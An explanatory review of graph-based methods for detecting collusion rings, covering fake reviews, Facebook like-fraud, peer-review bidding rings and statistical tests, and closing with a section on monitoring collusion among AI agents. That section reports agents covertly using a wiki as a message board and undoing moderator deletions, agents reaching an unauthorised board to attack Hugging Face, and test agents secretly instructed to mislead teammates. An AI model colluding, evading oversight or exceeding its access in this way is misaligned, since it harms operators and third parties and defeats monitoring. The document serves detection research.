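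Hooi and colleagues planted a block of 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products in an Amazon review graph with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They measured success with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that the algorithm flags. The F-measure was above 0.95, with and without camouflage, when the block's density was at least 0.04. This was a fairly easy test because a block of that density has 1,600 links, compared with about 2,400 in the entire original graph.

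Hooi and colleagues then ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of all possible links between them. They hand-labelled a random sample of 125 accounts from each side, mixed with two control groups so that the labellers didn't know which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged.

| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended | Advertised one of two follower-selling services |
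|---|---|---|
| Flagged followers | 57% | 41% |
| Flagged followed accounts | 40% | 26% |
| Unflagged, with similar follower counts | 25% | very few |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 12% | very few |

After excluding deleted, protected and suspended accounts, 62% of the detected followers had tweets showing that they used such services. The paper's summary states that a majority of all detected accounts had such tweets, but this is true only of the followers, and only with those exclusions. Still, the contrast with the control groups is strong evidence that FRAUDAR had found a real operation.

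A free-size search works well here because the block is so large that it has about 1,400 links per account, compared with about 35 for Twitter as a whole. The 20-member ring in the running example is hard for this search to find because it has fewer links per account than the platform around it.

### Page likes in lockstep

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) added time to the search to catch fake "likes" of Facebook Pages. It looked for at least n users who had all liked the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within one time window. Each Page has its own window, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting between Pages. A looser version lets each user miss a small fraction of the Pages.

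CopyCatch starts from a random like and finds other users who liked that Page at about the same time. It then looks for other Pages that those users liked together, and keeps adjusting the Pages and time windows to fit the group better. Facebook ran many of these searches in parallel on data with up to 10.4 billion likes.

Facebook kept its real settings secret, but suppose the thresholds are 20 users, five Pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages, and has as many accounts as possible like each Page in turn. All 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, but after that only 19 can like each Page within a week. The attacker can therefore add only 5,824 of the 100,000 possible likes at once. A better pattern could add more, but finding the best one is an extension of a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general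 when the paper appeared.

A ring with fewer than 20 accounts would never trigger the detector at these settings, because the thresholds exclude small groups to keep false alarms rare.

Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found that all of them involved deceit. Malicious browser extensions produced the likes in 13 clusters, and fake accounts did in five. The other four involved stolen passwords, malware and social engineering. So the account owners in most of the clusters were probably victims rather than colluders.

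The hand check doesn't show how many attacks CopyCatch missed. In a series of 20 runs on Facebook data, only about 13% of the users caught in each run after the eleventh were ones that earlier runs had missed. This suggests that the algorithm had found most of the groups it could find.

A test with planted attacks gives a better idea of how many attackers the search misses. Beutel and colleagues added 20 attacks to an artificial graph with 410 million links and set the detection thresholds at 50 users and 25 Pages. A single run caught nearly all the attackers in large attacks, with no false positives, but had trouble detecting attacks of exactly the threshold size.

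Random sampling probably explains most of these misses. Each run started from 5,000 random likes, and the 20 smallest attacks together contained only about 25,000 likes. On average, 0.3 of a run's starting points would have been in any of those 20 attacks, compared with more than 100 for the largest attacks. It would take about 65 runs to average one starting point in each small attack.

Later work also combined density with timing. *HoloScope* (2017) used sudden bursts of activity as well as the graph's structure, and had a higher F-measure than competing methods on labelled data from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblog. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found that FRAUDAR becomes less effective when fraudsters are less synchronized, which makes their block sparser.

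### Coordinated posts and payments

Recent studies of social media suggest that the results depend heavily on the type of link. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, only two of the five kinds of link, retweets and wording, still connected any accounts after pruning, so a search based on hashtags alone would have found nothing.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) tries to avoid flagging ordinary users by removing low-weight links and accounts with low eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for accounts with many well-connected neighbours. But eigenvector centrality tends to concentrate on the strongest cluster, so filtering by it could also remove a small, separate ring.

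In payment networks, researchers can measure how much money moves between accounts as well as count links. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Grab, a payments company in Southeast Asia. Risk specialists first list accounts that seem to be sending or receiving suspicious money. The algorithm then searches those lists for the group of senders and receivers with the highest possible flow between them per account. The analyst sets a minimum group size.

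The problem is NP-hard, but a peeling method comes within a factor of 3 of the best answer. The flow must also follow the order of payments, because an account can't pass on money before receiving it. In a small example from the paper, up to 7 units could flow through the network when timing was ignored, but only 2 when it was included. Accounting for timing raised detection accuracy from 64.93% to 82.39%.

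Jiang and colleagues also report that their method detects wash trading of NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Wash traders trade with themselves or with partners to fake demand. Their method has an advantage over most of the others here because it starts with a list of suspects.

Some trading fraud can be detected without searching for groups. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) applied three rules to trades in meme coins and found strong evidence of wash trading in 1,014 of 3,264 suspected cases. In 75% of these, the only rule that applied was that traders had bought and sold without taking market risk. In just 4%, it was that volume had moved in a circle.

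### Reviewers who bid for one another's papers

Academic peer review is a harder test because the colluders are real people with good reasons to interact. Computer science conferences often recruit authors as reviewers and let them bid by marking the papers they would like to review. Michael Littman described a collusion ring in Communications of the ACM in 2021. Its members shared their papers' titles, hid their conflicts of interest and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote very positive reviews.

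AAAI (2026), which runs a large AI conference, told its community in August that it had received evidence of possible attempts to coordinate bids so that pairs of authors would review each other's papers.

In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested whether bids and authorship alone could expose a ring. They used two datasets and assumed that all existing bids were honest.

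| | AAMAS | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 526 | 2,446 |
| Reviewers | 596 | 2,483 |
| Reviewers who were also authors | 398 | 984 |
| Bids | real, from a 2021 conference | artificial, modelled on a 2016 conference |
| Authorship | reconstructed from declared conflicts | real |

Both are small compared with the largest conferences. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers.

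Jecmen and colleagues built two kinds of graph. In the reviewer graph, a link runs from one reviewer to another if the first bid on at least one of the second's papers. In the reviewer–paper graph, each bid links a reviewer to a paper. A group's "bid density" in this graph is the number of bids its members made on one another's papers, divided by the number they could have made.

To plant a ring, the researchers picked k authors at random and added links or bids until the group reached a chosen density. They ran each detector 50 times per setting and measured overlap as the number of people in both the flagged group and the true ring, divided by the number in at least one of them. They didn't give the detectors the ring's size as an input, since a conference wouldn't know it.

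The exact free-size algorithm did very badly because it consistently returned far too many reviewers. Even a ring of 10 in which everyone bids on everyone else's papers has only 9 links per member in the reviewer graph, so the algorithm returns a larger group instead if one has more links per member.

Two other methods correct for group size. One subtracts a third of the possible links from a group's actual links, so adding a member raises the score only if that member is linked to more than a third of the existing members. The other, TellTail, compares a group's links with the number expected from how active its members are, and estimates how unusual the excess is.

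TellTail was the best method on the AAMAS reviewer graph and consistently found rings that were large and dense enough. But no method reliably found rings of up to 20 members with a density of up to 0.8. On the AAMAS reviewer–paper graph, FRAUDAR did very well on rings of at least 20 members with a bid density of at least 0.8, but it missed rings of 14 whose members had made every possible bid. Results were considerably worse on the reviewer–paper graph from the S2ORC dataset.

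Some of these rings were impossible to identify because honest groups were just as large and dense. Reviewers in the same field naturally bid on one another's papers. In S2ORC, many groups of four honest reviewers had bid on every paper they could within the group.

Honest groups don't explain all the failures. In the AAMAS data, no honest group of 8 to 12 reviewers had every possible link, but the detectors missed planted rings that did. When 10 colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group flagged by the best detector had an average overlap of only 31% with the ring. If it flagged ten people each time, about five would be colluders and five would be innocent.

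Better optimisation didn't help. When Jecmen and colleagues restarted one of the size-corrected searches from random points, it often found groups that scored higher but overlapped less with the true ring. The method was failing because it maximised the wrong score, so a faster or more exact algorithm would probably have made its results worse.

Undetected rings could still gain a lot. In the simulated assignment, each paper had three reviewers, and a bid doubled a reviewer's matching score for that paper. The table shows rings that the detectors usually missed. The last column is a rough estimate of how often a ring member's paper would go to another member if the conference assigned reviewers at random.

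| Data | Ring | Members' papers reviewed by another member | Members who benefited | Papers expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS | 16 people, bid density 0.8 | 30% | 54% | 8% |
| S2ORC | 26 people, bid density 0.8 | 26% | 42% | 3% |
| S2ORC | 14 people, link density 0.8 | 22% | 35% | 2% |

These rings may have been easier to detect than real ones because their members came from random parts of the conference. Real colluders are more likely to work in the same field, where their bids would blend in with those of honest colleagues. Shared expertise would also help them get assigned to one another's papers.

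### Rings with shared expertise

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with this kind of ring. Language models played 140 reviewers, 92 of whom had written at least one of the 100 papers. The colluders formed rings of two or three reviewers with matching interests and targeted only papers that suited their expertise.

When everyone bid honestly, 28–30% of the target papers went to at least one of the reviewers who would later collude over them. When they colluded, the share rose to 72–77%. Colluders then scored these papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did, on a ten-point scale.

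Zhou and colleagues ran several detectors on one honest version of the conference and two with collusion. They counted all positive bids, and then only the strongest. Each entry in the table shows how many colluders a method caught and how many people it flagged in total.

| Method | Bids counted | 18 colluders in 8 rings | 47 colluders in 20 rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy densest group | all positive | 16 of 89 | 42 of 77 |
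| FRAUDAR | all positive | 15 of 97 | 41 of 101 |
| FRAUDAR | strongest only | 6 of 36 | 9 of 21 |
| TellTail | all positive | 2.0 of 15.0 | 12.3 of 16.7 |
| TellTail | strongest only | 3.2 of 4.2 | 5.9 of 7.4 |

The greedy method caught nearly all the colluders by flagging nearly everyone. In the version with 18 colluders, 18% of the people it flagged were colluding, slightly below the 20% among all authors. TellTail was much more precise when it used only the strongest bids, but it missed more than 80% of the colluders. A method that returns a single group can't cover eight separate rings in one search, though an investigator could remove the group it finds and search again.

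A conference could also look at what reviewers do after the bidding. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. The method flags the group if its own papers lose more places than they would after removing the reviews of most random groups of the same size. Two other tests check whether the group lowered its competitors' scores, and whether reviewers disagreed unusually strongly about its papers. To avoid checking every possible group, the method first clusters reviewers with similar research interests.

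Rabinovitz and colleagues tested this on data from a 2021 machine-learning conference, with planted manipulation because no labelled rings were available. Comparing a suspected group with random ones could make honest colleagues' reviews look unusual too, since people in one field may share tastes and favour similar papers.

### The same detector on different rings

Researchers have tried FRAUDAR on several of these problems, which makes it easier to see what separates success from failure.

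| Data | Group | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 accounts and 200 products, density at least 0.04 | planted fraud | F-measure above 0.95 |
| Twitter follows | 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, density 0.68 | hand-labelled sample | about half fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
| AAMAS bids | at least 20 reviewers, bid density at least 0.8 | planted rings | found reliably |
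| AAMAS bids | 14 reviewers, bid density 1 | planted rings | missed |
| Simulated bids | 18 colluders in rings of 2 or 3 | known colluders | caught 15 but flagged 97 people |

A group's density doesn't reliably predict whether FRAUDAR will find it. The method found a planted Amazon block that had only 4% of its possible links, but missed a group of reviewers that had all of them. The Amazon block's size made up for its low density. Each fake account had about eight links to the fake products, while an honest user averaged just over one review.

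Hooi and colleagues compared four real graphs and concluded that how much fraud can hide depends mainly on the density of the densest honest groups. A graph of Wikipedia votes was denser overall than one of Amazon reviews, but less fraud could hide in it.

Some rings are much larger than others partly because colluders have different aims. A seller of followers has to deliver thousands of links, and a Page needs many likes to look popular. An author may need only one friendly reviewer, so a reviewer ring can succeed with very few links.

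Extra information helped in several cases. CopyCatch used the timing of likes, and the Grab system used the timing of payments and a list of suspects from Grab's specialists. Jecmen and colleagues gave their detectors only bids and authorship. They suggest adding the strength of bids, past co-authorship, and how closely each paper matches a reviewer's work.

The difference between large operations and small rings may be less clear than these results suggest, because researchers measured detection differently for each. On Facebook, they checked by hand only the clusters that CopyCatch had flagged. On Twitter, they also labelled 200 unflagged accounts, but a sample that small would be very unlikely to reveal a small ring among 41.7 million users. Small rings could therefore have escaped detection on both platforms. In the peer-review tests, researchers knew every colluder and could count the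 misses.

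## When does a dense group count as evidence of collusion?

Every graph with at least k nodes has a densest group of k, so finding one is not by itself evidence of collusion. Even without a ring, the example platform could by chance have a group of 20 with nearly 55 links. Real platforms have denser groups than that, because colleagues, families and fans of the same band have honest reasons to interact, and very active accounts tend to have links to each other.

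Standard statistics can make a group that arose by chance look real. *Post-selection inference for network structure* (Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie, 2026) gives an example with 84 nodes and 97 links, generated from a model in which every pair has the same chance of a link. A clustering algorithm then picked out a core of 12 nodes with a density of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the rest. The usual 95% confidence intervals are 0.11 to 0.31 for the core and 0.02 to 0.03 for the rest, so the difference looks significant. The usual interval is valid only if the analyst chooses the group before looking at the links.

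### Comparing the group with chance

A null model is a recipe for random graphs that resemble the real one in some respects but contain no collusion. An analyst can use one to test a dense group in four steps:

1. Choose a null model.
2. Generate many graphs from it, such as 999.
3. Search each graph for its densest group of k, using the same algorithm as on the real graph.
4. Count the simulated graphs whose best group has at least as many links as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

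A p-value of 0.001 means that no simulated graph matched the real one.

The hardness of DkS doesn't invalidate the p-value, because the search doesn't have to be exact. The same heuristic is run on the real and simulated graphs, and it can miss the densest group in either, so the comparison is still fair. A poor heuristic makes the test more likely to miss a ring, but it doesn't make a false positive more likely.

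He, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Communities*, describe three common null models.

| Null model | What it preserves | Honest groups it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | the total number of links, at least on average | chance groups of equally active accounts |
| Degree-preserving | each account's number of links | busy hubs |
| Known communities | the rate of links within and between communities | teams and families |

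Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) write in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* that researchers usually avoid the uniform model because almost any real network looks highly structured by comparison. The alternative was already in use in 1938, when Moreno and Jennings compared the preferred dining partners of 26 children with seven randomised versions in which each child still chose three partners.

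A program generates a degree-preserving graph by picking two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B. It skips any swap that would duplicate a link or join an account to itself. Every account keeps its number of links, but after enough swaps its partners are random. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) attempts 60 swaps per link, which would be about 30 million attempts for the example platform.

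### Hubs, teams and shared posts

Suppose the platform also has 20 popular accounts with 900 links each, while everyone else has about 100. The popular accounts have 95 links among themselves, as many as the ring has. Under the uniform model, both groups are far denser than chance could explain.

Under the degree-preserving model, popularity alone explains the links among the popular accounts. Each of them is linked to about 9% of ordinary accounts, while two ordinary accounts are linked only 1% of the time. The odds of a link are therefore about ten times higher when one account is popular and about a hundred times higher when both are, so two popular accounts have a roughly even chance of being linked. Rewired graphs have about 93 links among these 20 accounts, so the observed 95 is unremarkable. The ring's members have only about 110 links each, and rewired graphs have about two links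 among them.

But now the popular accounts can hide the ring. They form a group with about 93 links in each rewired graph, so the ring's 95 wouldn't look unusual in a test that compares only the best groups' link counts. He and colleagues describe another test, which counts the links among the same accounts in every simulated graph. This would compare the ring's 95 links with about two, but it doesn't correct for the fact that the group was found by searching.

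Bogerd, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting a planted community in an inhomogeneous random graph*, deal with both problems by giving each group the score

E · h(e/E − 1) / (k · ln(n/k)), where h(x) = (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x.

In this formula, e is the group's number of links and E is the number expected from its members' activity. The numerator measures how surprising the excess of links is. The denominator is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of that size, and dividing by it corrects for having searched for the densest one. Chance groups rarely score much above 1. The ring scores about 2.1 and the popular accounts about 0.

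Bogerd and colleagues estimate E from the links that leave the group, since collusion inside the group doesn't affect them. This gives about 2 for the ring, as rewiring does. But they also set a minimum for the estimate, which is about 60 on this platform and would keep the ring from being detected. The minimum is appropriate for their theorem about very large graphs, but rewiring is a better way to estimate E here.

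Scoring every group would take far too long, so an analyst would score only the groups a fast search finds. *A practical test for a planted community in heterogeneous networks* (Yuan and Wen, 2021) presents a polynomial-time test for whether a graph with very uneven activity contains a dense group.

A test against the degree-preserving model can still flag honest teams. Suppose each pair in a team of 50 colleagues interacts with probability 0.4. Each colleague has about 120 links in total, so the model predicts only two or three links among any 20 of them. The densest 20 probably have more than 100 links among them, so they look more suspicious than the ring. A model with known communities would preserve the team's high rate of contact, so the test wouldn't flag them. The communities should come from a source outside the graph, such as an organisation chart, because an algorithm that inferred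 them from the links might treat the ring as a community, and the test could then miss it.

Graphs of inferred links need a different kind of shuffle, because a group of honest accounts that shared the same popular post would look unusually dense compared with rewired graphs. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) shuffle the record of which account shared which item, while approximately preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity.

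In a Cuban information operation, for example, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity in their use of hashtags, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because accounts that active would usually overlap even more by chance. The typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500.

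This adjustment doesn't make detection reliable. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by suspicion in nine labelled datasets and measured how often an account from the operation ranked above an ordinary one. The best of their eight variants averaged about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the results ranged from nearly 100% for one Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one. They note that their model doesn't account for topics and communities, so a low p-value may reflect shared interests.

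Ordinary repeat contact could also look suspicious because of how the degree-preserving graphs are generated. One popular method cuts every link in half and joins the halves at random. Fosdick and colleagues show that this gives graphs with repeated links less weight than they would have if every distinct graph counted equally, and they consider it the wrong choice for most data with repeated links.

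### Correcting for the search

The same number of links can be strong evidence of collusion or no evidence at all, depending on how the group was found. Suppose a complaint names 20 accounts, and they turn out to have 10 links among themselves. A group of that size would have about two links by chance, and 10 or more only about once in 40,000 cases, so the links are strong evidence. But the platform has 4 × 10⁶¹ groups of 20, so about 10⁵⁷ of them should have at least 10 links by chance. If a search for dense groups had found these accounts instead, their 10 links would not be evidence of collusion.

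One correction is to multiply the p-value for a single group by the number of groups searched. *Testing for a Hidden Geometry in Random Graphs* (2026) uses this to limit the false-alarm rate of a search for the densest group. Simulation corrects for the search automatically, because the algorithm picks the densest group it finds in each simulated graph, just as it does in the real one. Simulation is usually less strict than multiplying, because overlapping groups have similar numbers of links and so aren't independent chances of a false alarm.

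Another option is to find the group in one part of the data and test it in another. Ancell, Witten and Kessler (2025), in *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network*, show how to do this with a single network. If the number of messages between each pair follows a Poisson distribution, assigning each message to one of two networks by coin toss makes the two networks statistically independent. For links that are either present or absent, their method finds groups in a copy of the network with some links randomly added or removed, then adjusts the calculation on the original network.

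In simulations with 5,000 networks, confidence intervals from the split data contained the true value as often as they should, but intervals computed from the same data used to find the ring missed it too often. Splitting leaves less data for finding the ring, however. It also requires links to be independent, and conversations among friends are not.

Auerbach and colleagues widen the confidence intervals instead of splitting the data. The wider intervals hold for all groups at once, however the analyst chose the groups. In 50 college Facebook networks, the evidence that students befriend others from their own graduation year survived this correction, but the evidence for similar patterns in gender and choice of major did not. The guarantee requires each group to be a substantial share of the network, so it probably wouldn't help with a group of 20 accounts out of 10,000.

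An analyst who tests many groups needs a further correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · r/m. It then flags the first r groups. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below 5%. With 10,000 groups and 999 simulations, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 200 groups reach that minimum. The analyst may need many more simulations.

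Even then, the procedure controls only how often the analyst mistakes chance for structure. A real team of friends counts as a correct discovery.

### When the size is unknown

An investigator who doesn't know k can't choose the size with the highest density. Kawase and Miyauchi (2017), in *The Densest Subgraph Problem with a Convex/Concave Size Function*, prove that the highest density never rises as k grows. This is because removing the least connected member of a group never lowers its density. Choosing k by density therefore favours pairs. Choosing the group with the most links instead would favour the whole platform.

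One solution is to divide the number of links by a penalty for size, such as k^α with α between 1 and 2. On the example platform, the ring scores higher than the whole platform only if α is above about 1.38. But once α is above about 1.05, dropping a ring member with only five links to the others improves the score. A penalty strong enough to rank the ring above the whole platform therefore also ranks the ring's densest core above the full ring. That may be acceptable, since an investigator can start with the core and look for the remaining members.

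One of the detectors in the peer-review tests subtracts a fixed share of the possible links, so the analyst has to decide in advance how dense a suspicious group should be.

Liu and colleagues point out that only the exact-k problem is sure to cover the densest groups of every size, because methods that penalise size can skip some of them. An investigator can instead solve DkS for a range of sizes and compare each result with what would be expected by chance at that size. The table shows rough estimates for the example platform, excluding the popular accounts and using Bogerd and colleagues' score.

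| Size | Links in the densest group | Density | Links expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 35 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | about 95 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 30 | about 128 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.7 |

Density falls steadily as the group size increases, but the score is highest near the ring's true size of 20. Below 20, the search finds only part of the ring, and above 20 it adds outsiders who have about three links to the group. Choosing the size is also a form of search, so the analyst should scan the same sizes in each simulated graph and compare the highest scores.

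The best-scoring group can still be too large. *Quantifying and Reducing Bias in Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured Anomalies* (Chitra, Ding and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem, in which each item has a random score and a hidden set of items has a higher average. It proves that a search over every possible set overestimates the hidden set's size on average, however strong the signal. The search picks up ordinary items that score highly by luck. The theorem doesn't cover graphs, but a search for collusion rings could make the same mistake and include innocent people.

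### From a flag to a finding

The probability that a group is innocent depends partly on how common collusion is, so it is not the same as the group's p-value. Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 candidate groups, of which 1% collude, using a detector that flags 90% of the colluding groups and 5% of the honest ones. The detector would flag about 90 colluding groups and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged groups would be honest.

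| | Colluding groups | Honest groups | Share that collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Also flagged by a second check | 72 | 25 | 74% |

The detector flags 585 groups, but only 90 of them are colluding. It performs well on both kinds of group, but honest groups are 99 times as common as colluding ones, so most of the groups it flags are honest.

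The last row adds a second check that flags 80% of colluding groups and 5% of honest ones. This raises the share of flags that are correct from 15% to 74%, but it also clears 18 of the rings. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A second measure of how often members interact would add much less, because it would flag the same close friends.

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate friends from colluders:

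- **Content.** Identical wording in supposedly independent reviews suggests copying, and messages may reveal an agreement.
- **Timing.** Members may repeatedly act within seconds of each other, or before the information they are responding to is public.
- **Payoffs.** Colluders should gain from their coordination, often at others' expense. In peer review, for example, an auditor can compare the group's scores for its own papers with outsiders' scores for the same papers.
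- **Interviews and audits.** These can turn up an innocent explanation that the graph doesn't contain, such as a shared employer. If the members are AI agents, an audit might also examine the models' internals.

Nilforoshan and Shah (2019), in *SliceNDice*, combine several types of evidence into a suspicion score before anyone reviews a case. They link advertisers who share attributes such as web addresses or internet addresses, and give more weight to rare matches, so a shared internet address counts for more than a shared country. A group scores higher if it is larger than another group of equal density, or smaller than another with the same number of links. They applied the method to more than 230,000 advertisers on Snapchat, using 12 attributes, and report a precision of 89%. They intended the scores partly to help decide which groups people should review first.

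How much evidence an auditor needs depends on what happens to a flagged group. If each group in the example had 20 members and no two groups shared a member, suspending everyone the detector flagged would punish 9,900 innocent people to stop 1,800 colluders. That would be worthwhile only if missing a ring did at least 5.5 times as much harm as wrongly punishing an honest group. After the second check, this ratio falls to about 0.35.

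An investigation harms an honest group much less than a suspension does, so a 15% chance of collusion may be enough to justify investigating. The same is true of steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a payment or adding an independent reviewer. Auditors should also investigate some unflagged groups at random. Otherwise they can't tell how many rings the detector misses, or whether the estimate that 1% of groups collude is right.

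## Can interaction graphs reveal collusion among AI agents?

AI agents are programs, now usually built on language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision. They can bid in auctions, review code and message each other, so a platform can build an interaction graph for them just as it can for human-run accounts. None of the studies reviewed applies a DkS solver to such a graph. Zhou and colleagues came closest, simulating a conference with language models as reviewers. They tried dense-group searches, but those searches did not fix the group's size.

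### What collusion means for agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the usual definition for people, which involves secrecy and often a broken law or rule. It is unclear whether a simple pricing algorithm intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Agents with the same goal can also collude, if their cooperation is undesirable.

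An auditor needs a definition of collusion that can be checked against logs. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with two conditions. The members of a group must have communicated, perhaps through other agents or by observing each other's actions, and they must all take an action that the system's operator regards as harmful. An interaction graph can provide evidence of the communication, but evidence of the harm has to come from elsewhere.

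In 2025 Hammond and colleagues found that most research on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to learning algorithms in simple settings. Only a few studies had looked at agents built on language models. They called for detection methods that work beyond a single market or task, and cited one early attempt, a 2022 measure based on information theory. They also recommended monitoring whole networks of agents, including the clusters that form and the agents at their centre, because a system can pass every test when tested alone and still contribute to harm in a network.

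### Teams in which everyone interacts

Developers often build small teams in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. In a team of five, all ten pairs then have an edge, so every subgroup has density 1 and the graph contains no information about who is colluding. The edges need to record what kind of interaction took place.

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting messages into support, questioning and neutral information. In its experiments, teams of five agents discussed each problem for up to three rounds, and two of the five had secret instructions to mislead the others. These attackers either endorsed each other to create a false consensus, joined forces to discredit one member, or rejected whatever outsiders proposed. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the false consensus tactic led the team to a wrong answer in 46% of cases, compared with 32% when two attackers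 planted false claims independently.

A monitoring agent turns the labelled messages into a weighted graph and looks for communities among the support edges. It uses clique percolation, which merges small cliques that differ by only one member. It then gives each community C a "loyalty" score:

total weight of support edges inside C / (|C| · (|C| − 1)).

This score is the density of a weighted, directed graph. To detect a false consensus, the monitor averages the score with how strongly the community questions outsiders. To detect exclusion, it averages the score with the share of outsiders that the community has questioned.

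GroupGuard therefore scores groups by density, but it doesn't search for the densest group of a given size. It could easily do so, since five agents form only 26 groups of two or more. Clique percolation may be a poor choice here. In its basic form, it can return exactly the two attackers only if neither has a support edge to anyone else, which is unlikely when they are trying to persuade the others.

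The graph layer alone was 63.4% accurate against a false consensus, little better than the 60% a detector would score by clearing everyone, if each agent counts as one decision. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when Tao and colleagues added a second stage, in which they questioned the suspects about imaginary conflicts at work. In one scenario, a colleague criticises the agent's schedule, and the most suspicious answer is to gather allies for a collective rebuttal. These questions closely match the attackers' instructions to gang up on dissenters, so they may work less well on agents that collude for other reasons.

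Across the three tactics and three models, the full system's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%. Against the false-consensus tactic, about 80% of the agents it flagged were attackers, and it caught about 89% of all attackers. With two attackers in every five agents, these figures imply that it also flagged about 15% of honest agents. That rate may be tolerable when attackers are so common, but most flags would be false if colluders were rare.

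The rule for finding a discredited member seems flawed. It requires the victim to receive questioning at least two standard deviations above average. Among five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, and one can reach two only if the other four are equal. If the monitor computes the average over the team's five members, the rule can hardly ever apply. Raising the threshold to three or four, which would make it impossible to meet, changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, so other parts of the system were probably catching these attackers.

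Tao and colleagues also report results for teams of 20, but all three accuracy figures are identical to the detection rates they give for teams of five. This may be a mistake, so it is unclear whether the method works in larger teams.

### Shared message boards

In 2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months, according to independent researchers known as the Nightingale Collective, cited by Fortune (2026). The agents posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, mostly to pass on answers to timed research questions. A volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting their posts.

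*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the wiki's public edit logs, which cover 13,692 revisions by 3,102 labelled agents. Murtuza paired revisions made to the same page within 24 hours of each other, much as studies of social media link accounts that share a post. To test whether the paired revisions came from different agents more often than chance would predict, Murtuza shuffled the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times and compared the counts.

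The first version of this test gave a false positive. The program had discarded every pair in which both revisions came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents. Shuffling the names could only lower the number of such pairs. The p-value was 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow, and it would have been just as small if the agents had ignored each other.

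The corrected test included all pairs, but only for agents with at least five revisions. Of the 27,162 pairs, 88.6% involved different agents, a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled data, because agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row. The overall pattern of co-editing therefore showed no sign of coordination, even though the agents were openly passing messages to each other.

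The text was much more revealing. Murtuza classified 4,320 revisions, almost a third of the total, as communication between agents. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. The count rose after a look at the posts, which were full of words such as "relay" and "cohort". The log also linked 62 revisions by 53 agents to specific moderator deletions that they undid, which is good evidence that the agents were acting against the site's interests.

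Other errors in the analysis would affect any graph built from such logs. Page names had different formats in two of the files, so at first none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page with a revision history. After a correction, 3,969 did. Another early version of the analysis removed agents with few edits before looking for restored pages, which excluded many of the short-lived agents that might have restored them.

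Busy pages were a further problem, because adding just eight of them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. The wiki's front page alone had edits from 342 agents, and without a time window it would link them all in a clique with 58,311 edges. Murtuza doesn't report searching for dense groups, but such a search would probably return the editors of a popular page. The test of the whole population also can't rule out a smaller ring within it.

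A shared board can make colluding agents hard to distinguish in an interaction graph. Redwood Research investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that should have had no contact with each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them joined the attack. If an edge linked any two agents that used the board, every pair would be linked, so the 700 attackers would be no more densely connected than the agents that didn't join the attack.

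DkS is also meant to find a small group among mostly honest agents, whereas more than half of these agents took part. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so any edge between two of them was already a sign that something had gone wrong, and an auditor wouldn't need to find a dense group.

One site's log may also contain only part of the graph. Two days after its first report on the wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites and had been active before and after the period that the Nightingale Collective first described. An auditor who saw only the wiki would have missed any links the agents formed elsewhere.

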